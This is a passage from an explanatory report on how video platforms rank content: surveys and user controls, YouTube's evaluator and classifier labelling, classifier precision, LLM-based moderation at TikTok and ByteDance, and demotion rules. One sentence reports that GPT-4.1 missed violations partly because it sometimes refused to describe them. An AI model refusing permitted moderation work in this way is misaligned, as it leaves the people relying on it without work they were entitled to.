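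TikTok's survey asks people whether they liked a video. It also asks whether the video is suitable for the platform and, if not, why. TikTok adds the predicted survey answers to the ranking score, each with its own weight. After this change launched, user reports fell by 1.75% and dislikes by 2.57%.

The timing of a survey also affects who answers it. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey at Kuaishou that appears only after someone has watched for seven seconds or through half the video. This makes the answers better informed, but it excludes people who leave immediately. Bakhshi and colleagues, by contrast, showed their surveys whether or not the viewer had skipped the video.

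### Why a rare "not interested" is worth having

User controls don't require the platform to choose whom to ask, but few people use them. Most platforms at the workshop reported that at most a few percent of users touch any ranking control other than following accounts. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (De Toni, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) found a higher share in a sample of 27,000 Kuaishou users, about 29% of whom flagged at least one video in a month with "do not recommend" or "report". Even so, more than 95% of those who flagged anything flagged less than 1% of what they saw.

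Design partly explains the low use of these controls. TikTok puts its "not interested" button behind a long press or inside the share menu. One platform at the workshop had increased the use of its controls as much as tenfold by making them easier to find or prompting people to use them. Facebook announced a "Not Interested" button for Reels in October 2025, according to Tubefilter's *Meta's TikTok-ification continues with a new algorithm for Facebook Reels* (2025).

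Workshop participants also speculated that a generative AI assistant could let people say in their own words what they want to see. They doubted that many would write full sentences, given how few press a button. That seems a fair worry, although people could use a sentence such as "no diet videos, but keep the recipes" to make a distinction they can't make with a button.

When people do use a control, they often reveal something that watch time misses. De Toni and colleagues found that viewers watched about the same share of a video whether or not they flagged it. Viewers who flagged a video only on its second appearance had watched it for half a second on average the first time and almost 11 seconds the second time, just before flagging it. A system that used only watch time would have counted the longer viewing as a sign of growing interest.

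Google found a similar pattern on YouTube Shorts. In *Mend the Measurement Gap*, Chang, Montazer and colleagues (2026) built a model that gives each view separate scores for how much the person consumed, how inclined they were to respond at all, and whether the response was positive or negative. Liked views and views with negative feedback scored about the same on consumption, but 1.7 to 2 standard deviations apart on the positive-or-negative scale.

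Rare negative feedback can also improve a feed for people who never give any, because a model can use a few users' feedback to predict what others would reject. An internal Facebook analysis from 2022, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, found that people used negative reactions about 0.5% as often as positive ones. When Facebook ranked posts with a model that predicted dislikes, trained on signals such as clicks on the X in a post's corner, the prevalence of "viral inflammatory content" fell by 8–10%. People sometimes organise to report or block posts they oppose, so some platforms cap the effect of such signals or give less weight to users who abuse them.

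### How watch time can outweigh an answer

Kuaishou shows its survey on about 0.5% of views, and fewer than 2% of those surveys get a click. At most one view in 10,000 therefore produces an answer, while nearly every view produces a watch time. A model trained on both survey answers and behavioural data adjusts a little after each example, so the behavioural data can outweigh the answers. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Modeling Passive-Negative Feedback for Short-video Sequential Recommendation*, judged explicit negative feedback too sparse to improve a model much and considered skips more promising.

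Li and colleagues deal with this by giving the survey answers their own parameters, which training on watch behaviour cannot change. A further training step then moves the main ranker's order closer to the survey model's. In week-long tests on two parts of the app, "dissatisfied" answers fell by 0.7% and 1.1%, and watch time rose by about half a percent in both.

The same imbalance can appear in the ranking score. Suppose the ranker predicts that a person will watch a video for 20 seconds. At 0.05 points per second, that adds 1 point to the score. The ranker also predicts that this person is five times as likely as usual to press "not interested", but that raises the chance only from 0.2% to 1%. This increase of 0.8 percentage points would need a weight of 125 to cancel out the watch-time score. An ordinary-looking weight of 5 would subtract only 0.04 points.

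Google's model for Shorts treats watch time, likes, dislikes and survey answers as imperfect measurements of the same underlying preference. It first predicts each of them from the video's length, the session and the person's habits, then explains what is left over with three numbers: consumption, whether the response is positive or negative, and a general inclination to respond. The ranker uses the first two but leaves out the third, since a person who responds a lot may be pressing dislike. The model predicted likes and dislikes better than the old one did, but completions slightly worse. In a 14-day test it raised YouTube's main measure of viewer enjoyment by 2.67%, though Chang and colleagues do not say how YouTube calculates that measure.

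The best outside evidence on whether a user control can outweigh watch time comes from a study of TikTok. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) trained an automated account to like cooking videos, copied its history to new accounts, and had the copies behave differently for 200 videos each. Cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching it, 16% for accounts that skipped it, and 4.75% for accounts that pressed "not interested". The 4.75% share was statistically indistinguishable from that of an account with no interest in cooking. The accounts that pressed the button had first watched each video, so in this experiment an explicit rejection clearly outweighed watch time.

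The effect did not always last. The researchers ran 15 longer trials on cooking, fitness and sports betting, then had some accounts start watching the topic again. The topic came back in 11 of the 15 trials where accounts had only skipped, and in 5 of the 15 where they had pressed the button. Real people are less consistent than these accounts and have many interests, so their results may well be worse. Two people interviewed for *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) said they often had to mark several videos before similar ones appeared noticeably less often. On Kuaishou, about 8% of the users who had flagged anything saw a video again after flagging it.

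### A better estimate is not an override

Surveys and user controls improve a platform's estimate of what a viewer wants. A source-quality or harm rule can go against what the viewer wants, even when that estimate is right.

Surveys often reduce the same content that the rules target, because many people dislike it. Rule violations fell by 0.34% in Meta's Reels test, and adding Facebook's earlier "worth your time" survey to the ranking of political posts reduced views of misinformation. But surveys don't protect people who enjoy misinformation, such as the satisfied flat-earther.

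Some survey questions have viewers judge on behalf of other people, such as when TikTok asks whether a video is suitable for the platform or Facebook asks whether a post is "good for the world". If the platform averages those answers and applies the result to everyone, it has made a quality score, which can overrule an individual's taste. Cunningham and colleagues add that a company can try out wordings until it finds an innocuous question whose answers justify a demotion it already wanted. The demotion may still be right, but the claim that users asked for it would then be a poor reason to think so.

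### Whether to believe what people say or what they do

The argument for stated preferences is that watch time can reflect alarm or inattention as well as enjoyment. A random survey also includes light users, whereas a small group of heavy users produces much of the engagement data. In a 2022 experiment that Cunningham and colleagues cite, people looked at tweets from their own engagement-ranked timelines and said whether they wanted to see that type of tweet. Their preference for the political tweets was 0.18 standard deviations lower.

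Stated preferences are also unreliable. They shift with the wording of the question, most people don't give them, and answering doesn't commit anyone to anything. Someone might give a lecture five stars because they admire it, yet never choose to watch another. Preferences also change over time. Kaplan and colleagues call the return of a topic a "relapse". The term fits a person trying to give up betting, but not someone who was tired of cooking videos for a month and now wants them back. The platform's log could look the same in both cases. It seems reasonable to give an old "not interested" more weight where the topic can do serious harm, but that requires a judgement about harm as well as about what the viewer wants.

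Companies also tend to check surveys against behaviour. Kuaishou's researchers saw that satisfied viewers engaged more than usual with the videos they had rated, and took this as a sign that the survey was valid. Meta's team favoured the question that best predicted return visits. These checks help show that the answers aren't noise, but a company that kept only the questions that agree with behaviour would discard the ones most able to correct behavioural data. Someone who wishes they could stop opening the app but can't might truthfully answer that they are "very likely" to return.

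## How videos are labelled authoritative, borderline or harmful

YouTube uses the judgements of outside evaluators to overrule a viewer's preferences. The evaluators assess only a sample of videos, and a classifier, a model that sorts items into categories, predicts how they would have judged the rest.

### From nine opinions to every video

The evaluators cannot take a video down. According to YouTube's *External evaluators and recommendations*, a separate group of reviewers enforces the Community Guidelines, the rules on what may stay on the site. A video can therefore comply with those rules and still get low ratings from the evaluators.

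To judge how authoritative a video is, evaluators consider whether it delivers on its promise or achieves its goal, how much expertise that goal requires, and the reputation of the speaker and the channel. According to YouTube's 2021 post, they also record the main topic and whether the video is mainly satire, since satire can contain many false statements without misleading anyone. YouTube promotes videos with higher scores more, but only for news and information.

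Evaluators answer a separate set of questions about borderline content: whether the video is inaccurate, misleading or deceptive, whether it is insensitive or intolerant, and whether it does or could do harm. YouTube combines the answers into one score for how likely the video is to be borderline or to contain harmful misinformation. It doesn't explain how it combines them, which matters because a video may meet only some of the criteria. A flat-earth video is inaccurate but does little direct harm, while a video showing how to perform a dangerous stunt may be accurate. If the score required both inaccuracy and harm, both videos might not be labelled borderline.

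For health videos, YouTube also relies on certified experts such as medical doctors. YouGov reported that each evaluated video gets about nine opinions. In a leaflet on recommendations, YouTube says its models learn from the consensus among evaluators. If that consensus is a simple majority, a video on which evaluators split five to four gets the same label as one on which all nine agreed.

The classifier learns which features of a video correlate with the evaluators' answers, without checking whether the video's claims are true. It should therefore do well on familiar conspiracy theories and badly on new rumours.

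### What Google asks its raters to do

YouTube's evaluators train on the same public guidelines as the people who rate Google's search results. Google's *General Guidelines* (2025) is mostly about websites but also covers videos and their creators. Raters first work out the purpose of a page and then whether it could cause harm. They rate how well it achieves its purpose only if it passes both checks. A harmful or deceptive page gets the lowest of nine possible ratings, however well made it is.

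Under that procedure, a polished but disturbing children's video should fail at the second step. In 2017, raters told BuzzFeed News that following their instructions meant promoting such videos, largely because of their production values. One rater completed more than 50 tasks on children's videos in about seven hours, or roughly eight minutes each.

Standards are strictest on what Google calls "Your Money or Your Life" topics, where an error could damage someone's health, finances or safety, or society as a whole. These topics include tsunami evacuation routes, but not music award winners. Content on these topics should agree with well-established expert consensus. Personal experience still counts for some purposes. A woman who has been pregnant can usefully explain how she arranged her pillows to sleep, but advice on which sleeping pills are safe in pregnancy should come from an expert.

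Google tells raters to count one-sided or polarising content as harmful misinformation only if it could cause harm and is also clearly inaccurate, contrary to expert consensus or without reasonable evidence. A claim that lemons cure cancer qualifies, but an argument about which country has the best healthcare system does not.

Google says that it uses ratings in search to measure how well its systems work, and that they don't directly affect where a page appears. On YouTube, ratings also train the classifiers, so a mistake that many evaluators make consistently could affect millions of videos, even though one evaluator's answer won't noticeably change a video's ranking.

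### Labelling the source or the video

A platform can label a source, such as a channel, or a single item. Source-level labels include a channel's reputation, a list of accredited health providers, and outside ratings of news sites, such as those sold by the company NewsGuard. These labels take little work, and they apply to a new video as soon as it goes up. Google's guidelines give the example of the Cleveland Clinic, which ranks among the best hospitals in the United States, so raters can conclude that users can trust the medical information on its website.

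That inference fails when a good source publishes a bad video. Accreditation checks a doctor's licence, for example, but a licensed doctor can still recommend a useless remedy. Reputation also depends on the topic. Google warns that a go-to source for funny videos may be untrustworthy on finance, so a single score for a whole channel would apply trust earned on one subject to others. Ratings of news websites also leave out the many YouTube news commentators who have no website.

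Source labels also miss good videos from unknown people. Google tells raters to treat an ordinary person's lack of reputation as neither a good nor a bad sign. But if the system gives more promotion to sources with more authority, accurate videos from a nurse with no public reputation will still rank below a hospital's.

Item-level labels can catch these cases, but they require a person or a model to interpret what is said in the video. They can also contradict the source label. During the pandemic, YouTube removed a discussion between Florida's governor and a panel of scientists, citing medical misinformation. A system based only on the speakers' offices and credentials would probably have promoted it.

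In 2022, YouTube wrote that evaluators assess both the channel and the video, which is sensible because each kind of label misses something. Google tells raters to put harm above reputation when the two conflict. They should check even government and university pages for harm, and give harmfully misleading information the lowest rating whoever published it.

### Why most of a good classifier's flags can be wrong

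When borderline videos are rare, most of a classifier's flags can be wrong even if it wrongly flags only a small share of other videos. Suppose that 1% of 1,000,000 videos are borderline, and a classifier catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It flags 8,000 of the 10,000 borderline videos and 19,800 of the other 990,000, so only 29% of its 27,800 flags are correct.

In general, if p is the share of videos that are borderline, c the share of those that the classifier catches and f the share of other videos that it wrongly flags, then

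share of flags that are right = p·c / (p·c + (1 − p)·f)

Engineers call this share "precision" and c "recall". When p is small, even a low f produces more false flags than true ones, because so many acceptable videos can be wrongly flagged.

A classifier usually produces a probability, and the platform decides how high it must be before a video gets the label. With a higher threshold, the classifier wrongly flags fewer videos but misses more borderline ones. The middle row of the table below repeats the example above, and the other two rows use invented but plausible error rates for the same classifier.

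| Threshold | Borderline videos caught | Other videos wrongly flagged | Borderline videos missed | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9,500 (95%) | 79,200 (8%) | 500 | 11% |
| Middle | 8,000 (80%) | 19,800 (2%) | 2,000 | 29% |
| High | 6,000 (60%) | 2,970 (0.3%) | 4,000 | 67% |

The best threshold depends on how the platform uses the label. Even the high threshold looks too low for deleting videos, since a third of the deletions would be mistakes. The middle one could be justified for demoting videos slightly, and a platform might choose the low one if it has people check every flag before acting.

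A platform can also improve precision by searching a smaller pool. Suppose a first filter that uses little compute narrows the million videos to 100,000 and keeps all 10,000 borderline ones. With the same error rates, the classifier again finds 8,000 of them but wrongly flags only 1,800 others, so 82% of its flags are right. The real gain would be smaller, because the filter would remove some borderline videos and the acceptable videos left in the pool would be the hardest to distinguish from borderline ones.

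### Language models as labellers

*Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system used at TikTok in which a lightweight model screens videos and a multimodal language model, which can process images as well as text, examines those that remain. The system raised the volume of automatic moderation by 41%, using 1.5% of the computation needed to run the language model on every video.

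ByteDance has since replaced more than 1,000 classifiers, each built for a single policy, with one language model. The model, presented in *UNIVID* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), first writes a description of the video that mentions anything relevant to the rules, and other models use this description to decide whether the video breaks them. Human reviewers can also read the description to see why the system flagged the video. The model costs about $180 per million videos, compared with more than $3,000 for commercial models. One of those, GPT-4.1, also missed more violations, partly because it sometimes refused to describe them.

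In a simulation, the new system cut missed violations, weighted by views, from 0.255% to 0.146%. ByteDance's "overkill" rate, a measure of wrongful flags, fell from 35.4% to 22.3%, though wrongful flags remain common. Catching more violations still meant more wrongful flags. When the engineers gave the model access to similar past violations, it caught 53.6% of the violations that had previously slipped through, up from 51.1%, but its precision fell from 85.4% to 78.3%.

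TikTok also uses language models to do the job of human raters, including producing the labels that train smaller models. In *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that a model given the full guidelines for sexually suggestive content caught only 22% of cases because it overlooked details in the long document. They split the guidelines into 17 smaller rules, asked the model about each one separately, and flagged a video if it broke any of them. Recall rose from 22% to 47.5%, while precision fell from 96.5% to 91.8%, as one would expect when an error on any of the 17 rules can wrongly flag a video.

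The team then let the model look up examples, read longer definitions and zoom in on part of a frame. One rule about visible cleavage took 26 words in the original guidelines and nearly 1,000 in the expanded version. The best version combined this model with an older classifier and reached these results:

| Type of content | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Sexually suggestive | 88.5% | 75.1% |
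| Poor quality | 96.6% | 95.0% |
| Clickbait | 70.1% | 79.3% |

Clickbait is the closest of these to YouTube's question of whether a video delivers on its promise, and it has the lowest precision. Poor quality is much easier to identify because it includes obvious features such as static images or missing sound.

About half the videos in these tests broke the rule being tested, so the precision figures don't apply to an ordinary feed. The results for sexually suggestive content imply that the system wrongly flagged about 9% of acceptable videos. If only 1% of videos were sexually suggestive, the same error rates would mean that about 8% of flagged videos were correctly flagged. The true figure could be higher if the acceptable videos in the test were unusually hard to judge. TikTok also keeps people involved in labelling. The models matched the quality of human labelling while cutting human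 work by 27% for sexually suggestive content, 52% for clickbait and 85% for misleading promotions.

All these scores measure agreement with human labels, which are uncertain. *MetaHarm* (2025) is a collection of 19,422 YouTube videos labelled by crowdworkers, GPT-4-Turbo and "domain experts". The experts were ten students of communication and digital media who had trained for the task and were told to skim videos longer than five minutes. Different language models also produce substantially different labels for the same items, which is why *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (2026) compares four of them. A platform that changes its model may therefore change which videos get a label without changing any rule.

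### Videos that do harm only in quantity

A video about cutting calories may be accurate, well meant and harmless to nearly everyone who sees it, but a teenager with an eating disorder may be worse off after seeing sixty such videos in an evening. Suppose a classifier gives each video a 3% chance of being harmful and flags only those above 50%. It will pass all sixty, and each decision may be correct for the individual video, but the classifier doesn't measure the effect of seeing them all.

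A more accurate classifier would not solve this, because a quality score is the same for every viewer, whereas this harm depends on who is watching and what else they have seen. Under Google's guidelines, raters should treat a page as harmful if there is a reasonable possibility that viewing it would harm the people most at risk, and should give the lowest rating to content that promotes anorexia. But raters judge one page at a time. If they applied that standard to every video that might add to a harmful pattern, they would have to flag much of what people post about food and fitness.

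A more practical approach is to label videos by topic and limit how many on a given topic appear close together, as TikTok does with what it calls dispersion. It is much easier to judge whether a video is about dieting than whether it is harmful. Someone still has to decide which topics become harmful when people see many videos about them. The labels also need to be quite specific, because a limit on everything about eating disorders would hold back videos from people who have recovered from one.

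### The dispute over authority

YouTube argues that on news, politics, medicine and science "there is no substitute for authoritativeness". Critics reply that such labels favour established outlets. The guidelines give this criticism some support, because Google's examples of evidence for a good reputation include journalistic awards, news coverage, Wikipedia articles and recommendations from professional societies, all of which take time to acquire. When YouTube described what would appear beside a video about the COVID-19 vaccine, it named Vox and Bloomberg as sources.

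Defenders answer that every ranking favours something. Ranking by popularity favours people who already have an audience, and ranking by watch time favours people who are good at holding attention, which has little to do with being right about a subject such as vaccines. This is a good argument against the idea that a ranking can be neutral, but it doesn't show that awards and press coverage are a fair test of reliability. A new outlet with careful reporting could reasonably complain that they are not.

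The other main criticism is that authority labels fail when official bodies are wrong. In early 2020, for example, American health officials advised the general public against wearing masks, then reversed that advice in April. Checking official pages for harm offers limited protection, because raters compare them with expert consensus, which is often the source of the official advice. If that consensus is wrong, raters who follow the guidelines perfectly can give a bad rating to someone who correctly disagrees with it.

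For most medical questions, expert consensus is still a far better guide than a confident stranger on YouTube. Relying on it is riskiest early in a crisis, when the evidence is thin and many people are looking for answers. Google refers to "well-established" consensus, so raters could treat a new question as unsettled, but it is harder to know whether they do so under time pressure.

Defenders also point out that the rating guidelines are public, which helps because anyone can read the criteria and argue with them. But the guidelines don't show which videos have which label, how often the classifier is wrong, or where YouTube has set the threshold. A creator whose views have fallen can't tell from them whether the cause was a borderline label or a dull video.

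A YouTube spokesperson told Gizmodo, "We don't determine what is borderline under our policies", and said that the company relies on human evaluators and experts. Gizmodo found it troubling that unknown outsiders had this role. The spokesperson understated YouTube's part. Evaluators judge individual videos, but YouTube chooses the questions, combines the answers and sets the score at which a video counts as borderline.

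### YouTube's looser rules

YouTube has relaxed several of the rules that decide what it removes. According to Cheddar, in 2023 it stopped removing false claims of widespread fraud in past American presidential elections, and in 2024 it retired its separate COVID-19 rules. In December 2024 it told moderators to be more lenient with videos in the public interest, which include discussions of elections, race, gender, immigration and other political or social issues. The change became public in June 2025, when the New York Times reported it in an article that The Star republished as *YouTube loosens rules guiding the moderation of videos* (2025).

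YouTube used to remove such a video if a quarter of it broke the rules. The threshold is now half, which raises the limit for a three-hour podcast from 45 minutes to 90. In training material, YouTube told moderators to avoid restricting a video when its value as free expression might outweigh the risk of harm, and to consult a superior if they were unsure.

One real case in the material was a video that falsely claimed COVID-19 vaccines alter people's genes. YouTube left it up because it covered recent actions by the US health secretary and didn't explicitly recommend against vaccination. Another was a video of more than three hours in which a South Korean commentator imagined the country's former president being guillotined. YouTube considered the risk low, partly because such an execution "is not feasible".

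YouTube's stated reasons are that the meaning of "public interest" keeps changing and that it wants to "protect free expression on YouTube while mitigating egregious harm". It removed 192,586 videos for hate and abuse in the first quarter of 2025, 22% more than a year earlier. It was therefore still enforcing these rules, but the figure doesn't show how many more videos it would have removed under the old threshold. Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, argued that changes like this one and Meta's decision to end fact-checking in the United States save companies money and keep more engaging content online. *YouTube details out criteria for educational, artistic, and public interest exceptions* (Naidu, 2025) reported in December 2025 that YouTube had added public-interest exceptions to its published rules, with campaign speeches and parliamentary proceedings among the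 examples.

In September 2025, a lawyer for Alphabet, YouTube's parent company, wrote to the House Judiciary Committee that creators banned under the retired COVID-19 and election rules could apply to return. The letter, which Fox News obtained, cited the company's commitment to free expression. It also said that Biden administration officials had "pressed the Company" about COVID-19 videos that didn't break its rules, but that the company had enforced its policies independently.

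House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2025) responded that none of the 20 Alphabet employees interviewed by the committee had described coercion. One, a public health executive at YouTube, denied ever feeling compelled to change how they thought about authoritative health information. The Democrats suggested that Alphabet had written the letter to please President Trump, whose lawsuit it settled for $24.5 million days later. The testimony and the letter conflict less than either party implies, because officials can press a company without forcing it to act. Both parties believe a government can influence what YouTube treats as acceptable, which is a good reason to make more of the labelling process public.

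In its letter, Alphabet also promised not to give fact-checkers the power to label content or act on it. But YouTube's evaluators still judge accuracy, and the changes to removal rules don't necessarily affect their work. The video about vaccines and genes could stay up under the public-interest exception and still get a borderline label, since its central claim contradicts expert consensus. YouTube may also have become more cautious about labelling political videos. In 2022, it gave news, politics, medicine and science as examples of topics on which it recommended authoritative videos. The current list, in YouTube's statement on recommendations, has personal finance in place of politics.

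## How a label changes the ranking

A borderline label affects a video's ranking only if a rule uses it to change the video's score or its place in the feed. Platforms use several such rules, and the same label can keep a video from being seen under one rule but leave it in first place under another.

A hypothetical feed of three videos shows the differences. The platform has flagged video A as borderline, but the ranker gives it a score of 0.90 for predicted engagement. B is an ordinary video with a score of 0.70, and C, from an authoritative source, has 0.50. With no override, the viewer sees A, then B, then C.

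### Exclusion

Exclusion drops every flagged video from the list, so only B and C remain. A would stay out whatever its score, even if it rose to 1,000.

YouTube said in its 2021 post that it first excluded videos from recommendations in 2011, when it built classifiers for racy and violent videos and stopped recommending the ones they flagged. It did the same in 2016 for videos likely to show minors in risky situations. It demoted tabloid-style videos in 2015 and borderline ones in 2019 instead of excluding them. The company doesn't explain the difference, but misinformation is presumably harder to identify than violence, and a creator whose video is wrongly excluded loses every recommendation of it, including those to people who would have valued it most.

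Exclusion also creates a sharp cutoff. If the platform excludes every video that its classifier rates at least 50% likely to be borderline, a video at 51% is excluded while one at 49% keeps its full score.

X excludes many posts before it scores any. According to PPC Land, the code X published in January 2026 drops posts that are too old, that the viewer has already seen, or that come from accounts the viewer has blocked or muted. Most of these filters carry out the viewer's own wishes. Antipov reported that the August release added filters that can quietly remove a post from recommendations to strangers.

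A milder rule moves flagged items to the end of the list. *Re-ranking Using Large Language Models for Mitigating Exposure to Harmful Content* (2025) proposes this for feeds such as the YouTube homepage, using a language model to identify harmful items. It recommends this over deletion because it reduces exposure while preserving diverse viewpoints and freedom of expression. A would come last whatever its score, but the effect depends on the length of the list. Few people scroll to the end of a long homepage, but in an app that loads ten short videos at a time, a viewer reaches the last one after nine swipes.

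### Demotion by a multiplier

The platform can instead multiply a flagged video's score by a number m between 0 and 1:

new score = m × score

If m is 0.5, A's score falls from 0.90 to 0.45 and A ranks last. If A's predicted engagement then rises to 1.50, perhaps because this viewer has just watched several similar videos, its halved score is 0.75. A ranks first again, although neither the label nor the rule has changed.

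If a label multiplies a video's score by m, the flagged video outranks an unflagged one with score s whenever its score before the multiplier is above s/m. If the label halves the score, the flagged video needs more than twice the predicted engagement. A harmful video can therefore still outrank unflagged ones under a fixed multiplier if its predicted engagement is high enough.

*Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports from internal documents that the average Facebook post scored a few hundred and that Facebook could halve the score of a post it considered bad. In 2019 a Facebook data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit. A few posts scored as high as a billion, and halving their scores still left them at the top of the feed. An employee wrote, "Scary thought: civic demotions not working."

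A larger cut would have made little difference to the highest-scoring posts. According to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, the cuts ranged from 50% to 90%, and a 90% cut leaves a billion-point post with 100 million. Its score would have to be halved about 22 times to reach that of an average post. Boosts elsewhere in the formula added to the problem, since Facebook could weight live video up to 600 times as heavily as other posts. Halving did push most flagged posts far down the feed, according to Nieman Lab (2021), but it failed on those with the highest scores.

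Capping scores before the demotion would solve this. If no score can exceed 1.00, A's score drops from 1.50 to 1.00, and the demotion then lowers it to 0.50, below B's. But a cap also erases differences among the most engaging ordinary videos, so engineers have a reason to avoid one.

Using a multiplier to demote a post also fails when its score is negative, which can happen in a weighted sum with large penalties. Halving a score of −0.40 gives −0.20, which moves the flagged post up.

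X has written a stronger multiplier but not switched it on. Mick found code for a 70% cut to the scores of posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow. It would apply when a post's reposts exceed 7% of its likes, or when its link clicks are unusually high, which X calls "negativity". The cut would lower A's score to 0.27, and A would need a score above 2.33 to overtake B. The trigger depends only on user behaviour, so X wouldn't need anyone to judge whether a post was true, but it would also lower the score of a useful warning that many people repost without liking.

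### Penalties and bonuses in points

A penalty can also take a fixed number of points off the score. If flagged videos lose 0.45, A again falls from 0.90 to 0.45. At 1.50, however, it keeps 1.05, compared with 0.75 under halving. The two rules differ in how much they demand of A, depending on what else is in the feed:

| Score of the best unflagged video | Score A needs if the platform halves it | Score A needs if the platform subtracts 0.45 |
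|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| 0.70 | 1.40 | 1.15 |
| 1.50 | 3.00 | 1.95 |

Halving a labelled video's score is stricter than subtracting a fixed amount when the competing videos score high, but more lenient when they score low. Low-scoring competition is common with obscure conspiracy theories, because few reputable channels make videos about them. A multiplier such as halving may therefore have the least effect on topics where the platform has little else to recommend.

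*First, do no harm* (2026), a proposal for keeping suicide-related content away from people at risk, makes the points depend on the viewer. Its formula is

new score = max(0, relevance − α·v·ρ + β·v·τ)

where v is the viewer's vulnerability, from 0 for stable to 1 for extreme crisis, ρ is how harmful the item is, and τ is how likely it is to calm someone down. The platform sets α and β, which control the sizes of the penalty and the bonus.

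Suppose both are 1, A has a harm of 0.8, and C is a calming video with τ = 0.6. For a viewer with v = 0, nothing changes. At v = 0.5, A falls to 0.50 and C rises to 0.80, so the order becomes C, B, A. Unlike a quality score, which is the same for everyone, this adjustment depends on the viewer, and it leaves most people's feeds unchanged. But v has to be inferred by some other method, such as analysing what the person writes. Someone in crisis who writes nothing might get a v of 0 and no protection. The platform would also have to keep an estimate of every user's mental state, which many users would reasonably object to.

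### Boosts and reserved places

The platform can also change the order by raising C's score. Multiplying it by 1.5 takes C from 0.50 to 0.75, which puts it above B but still below A. The multiplier would have to be more than 1.8 to put C first, but 1.5 is enough if the platform also halves A's score. YouTube uses both methods but hasn't published the size of either adjustment.

Enough engagement can outweigh a boost too, so a rival video can still rank higher. A boost can also raise a video that doesn't suit the viewer. If the viewer skips C, the ranker gets a new record of someone rejecting an authoritative source, and C may start from a lower score next time.

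A platform can reserve a place, often called a shelf, for the best video from a chosen group, whatever its score. X does something like this for new posts. According to Mick, an original post from an account with fewer than 50,000 followers can be shown to strangers as a trial, at around the 16th place in the feed. A platform could equally reserve first place for a health agency.

*The Ranking Effect* (Chan, Saha and colleagues, 2025) tested how much a post's rank affects whether people choose to read it. In the study, 585 American Reddit users each looked at screenshots of ten popular posts and picked one to three to read further. The researchers rotated the posts so that different people saw the same post at different ranks but with mostly the same neighbours. Moving a post from the top to somewhere between sixth and tenth cut the odds that a participant would pick it by about 40%. If 30%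 of people would pick a post at the top, about 20% would pick it at the lower ranks. Participants rarely mentioned position as a reason for their choices.

Rank did not significantly affect how relevant, trustworthy or well made people thought a post was. A shelf will therefore probably bring a source more attention, but on this evidence it won't make people trust the source more. The experiment used still images of a list that people could scan. In a swiped feed, the top video plays automatically, so first place probably matters more.

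### Different weights for sensitive topics

Platforms can also change the ranking formula for a whole topic:

score = w₁(topic) × P(watch) + w₂(topic) × P(comment or share) + …

Facebook changed its ranking of political posts by removing the weight on predicted comments and shares. Two other platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe also reported ranking political and health content differently. Participants had found that the conflict between quality and engagement was stronger on these topics, and especially strong for posts that had spread through long chains of resharing.

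Suppose all three videos in the example are about politics. A's score includes 0.50 from predicted watching and 0.40 from predicted comments and shares. B gets 0.60 and 0.10, and C gets 0.45 and 0.05. If the platform sets the weight on comments and shares to zero, the scores become 0.50, 0.60 and 0.45, and B moves ahead of A. The platform needs to know only that the videos are political, not whether A is false, so this form of override is easier to defend against complaints of bias.

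Its weakness is that it lowers the scores of good and bad videos on the topic alike. C has lost points too and still ranks below A. A football clip that scores 0.40 for watching and 0.25 for comments and shares keeps its total of 0.65, because the old weights still apply to sport. The clip used to rank below B and now ranks first. Unless the platform rescales the political scores, the feed will contain less politics of every kind. Some viewers may welcome that, but it's a different goal from showing them better political videos.

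### Limits on similar videos

A limit on repetition lowers a video's score because of what appears before it. X multiplies a post's score by a decay factor that depends on how many posts by the same author come before it, according to nisalrenuja's guide to the May 2026 code. Another factor adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow.

Suppose that A's channel has two more candidate videos, with scores of 0.85 and 0.80, and that each repeat from the same channel multiplies the score by a further 0.7. The second video falls to about 0.60 and the third to 0.39. The feed would have opened with all three of the channel's videos, but the order is now A, B, the channel's second video, C, and its third. The rule therefore puts fewer such videos near the top but doesn't demote the most engaging one, A, which stays first.

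Platforms differ in what they count as similar. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system* describes a rule that mixes types of post so that people don't get several videos in a row. When YouTube announced its borderline rule in 2019, it also said it had begun recommending videos on a wider set of topics, after viewers complained of getting endless cookie videos once they had watched a single recipe. A limit by author doesn't prevent repetition when ten creators each make the same video. The same conspiracy theory can also get past a limit by format if it appears in a video, a photo and a text post.

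Rules that increase variety can even make manipulation worse. *CoSimRec* (2026) simulates groups of fake accounts that push an obscure item by linking it to 20 popular ones. Across six combinations of data and recommender, variety rules often failed to reduce the item's spread or increased it, probably because an obscure item looks like variety. A penalty on accounts that act at the same time helped in all six. How the item gained its engagement was therefore a more useful signal than its content.

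### A ceiling on exposure

All of these rules adjust scores or positions and leave total exposure to follow from that. A platform could instead set the exposure it will accept and let the ranker do its best within that limit:

maximise E[ranking quality] subject to E[share of harmful videos shown] ≤ α

E is an average over viewers, and α is the ceiling. Ranking quality could mean predicted engagement or any other target. De Toni and colleagues use this form but replace "harmful" with "unwanted", meaning videos that the viewer would flag.

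A ceiling and a multiplier have different effects when demand changes. Suppose that 100 viewers each get one recommendation, and that A scores more than twice as high as B for 10 of them. If a multiplier halves A's score, A goes to those 10. If a news event raises that number to 30, A goes to 30. With a ceiling of 10%, A still goes to only 10, because the ranker in effect increases the penalty on A until its total fits. In 2021 YouTube set a company-wide ceiling as a goal, which was to keep views of borderline videos from recommendations below 0.5% of all views. YouTube doesn't say in the post that the ranker enforces it.

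Enforcing a ceiling with a score threshold can empty the list, as De Toni and colleagues prove. Under this method, the platform drops every video that scores below the threshold, and raises the threshold until the unwanted share is low enough. In their example, the unwanted video has a relevance score of 5 and the other three have 1, so any threshold high enough to remove the unwanted video also removes the others. The same would happen with A, B and C. The platform therefore needs a score that puts unwanted videos at the bottom, such as the predicted chance that a viewer won't flag the video.

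To choose the threshold, the researchers set aside data from n cases and look for the lowest one at which

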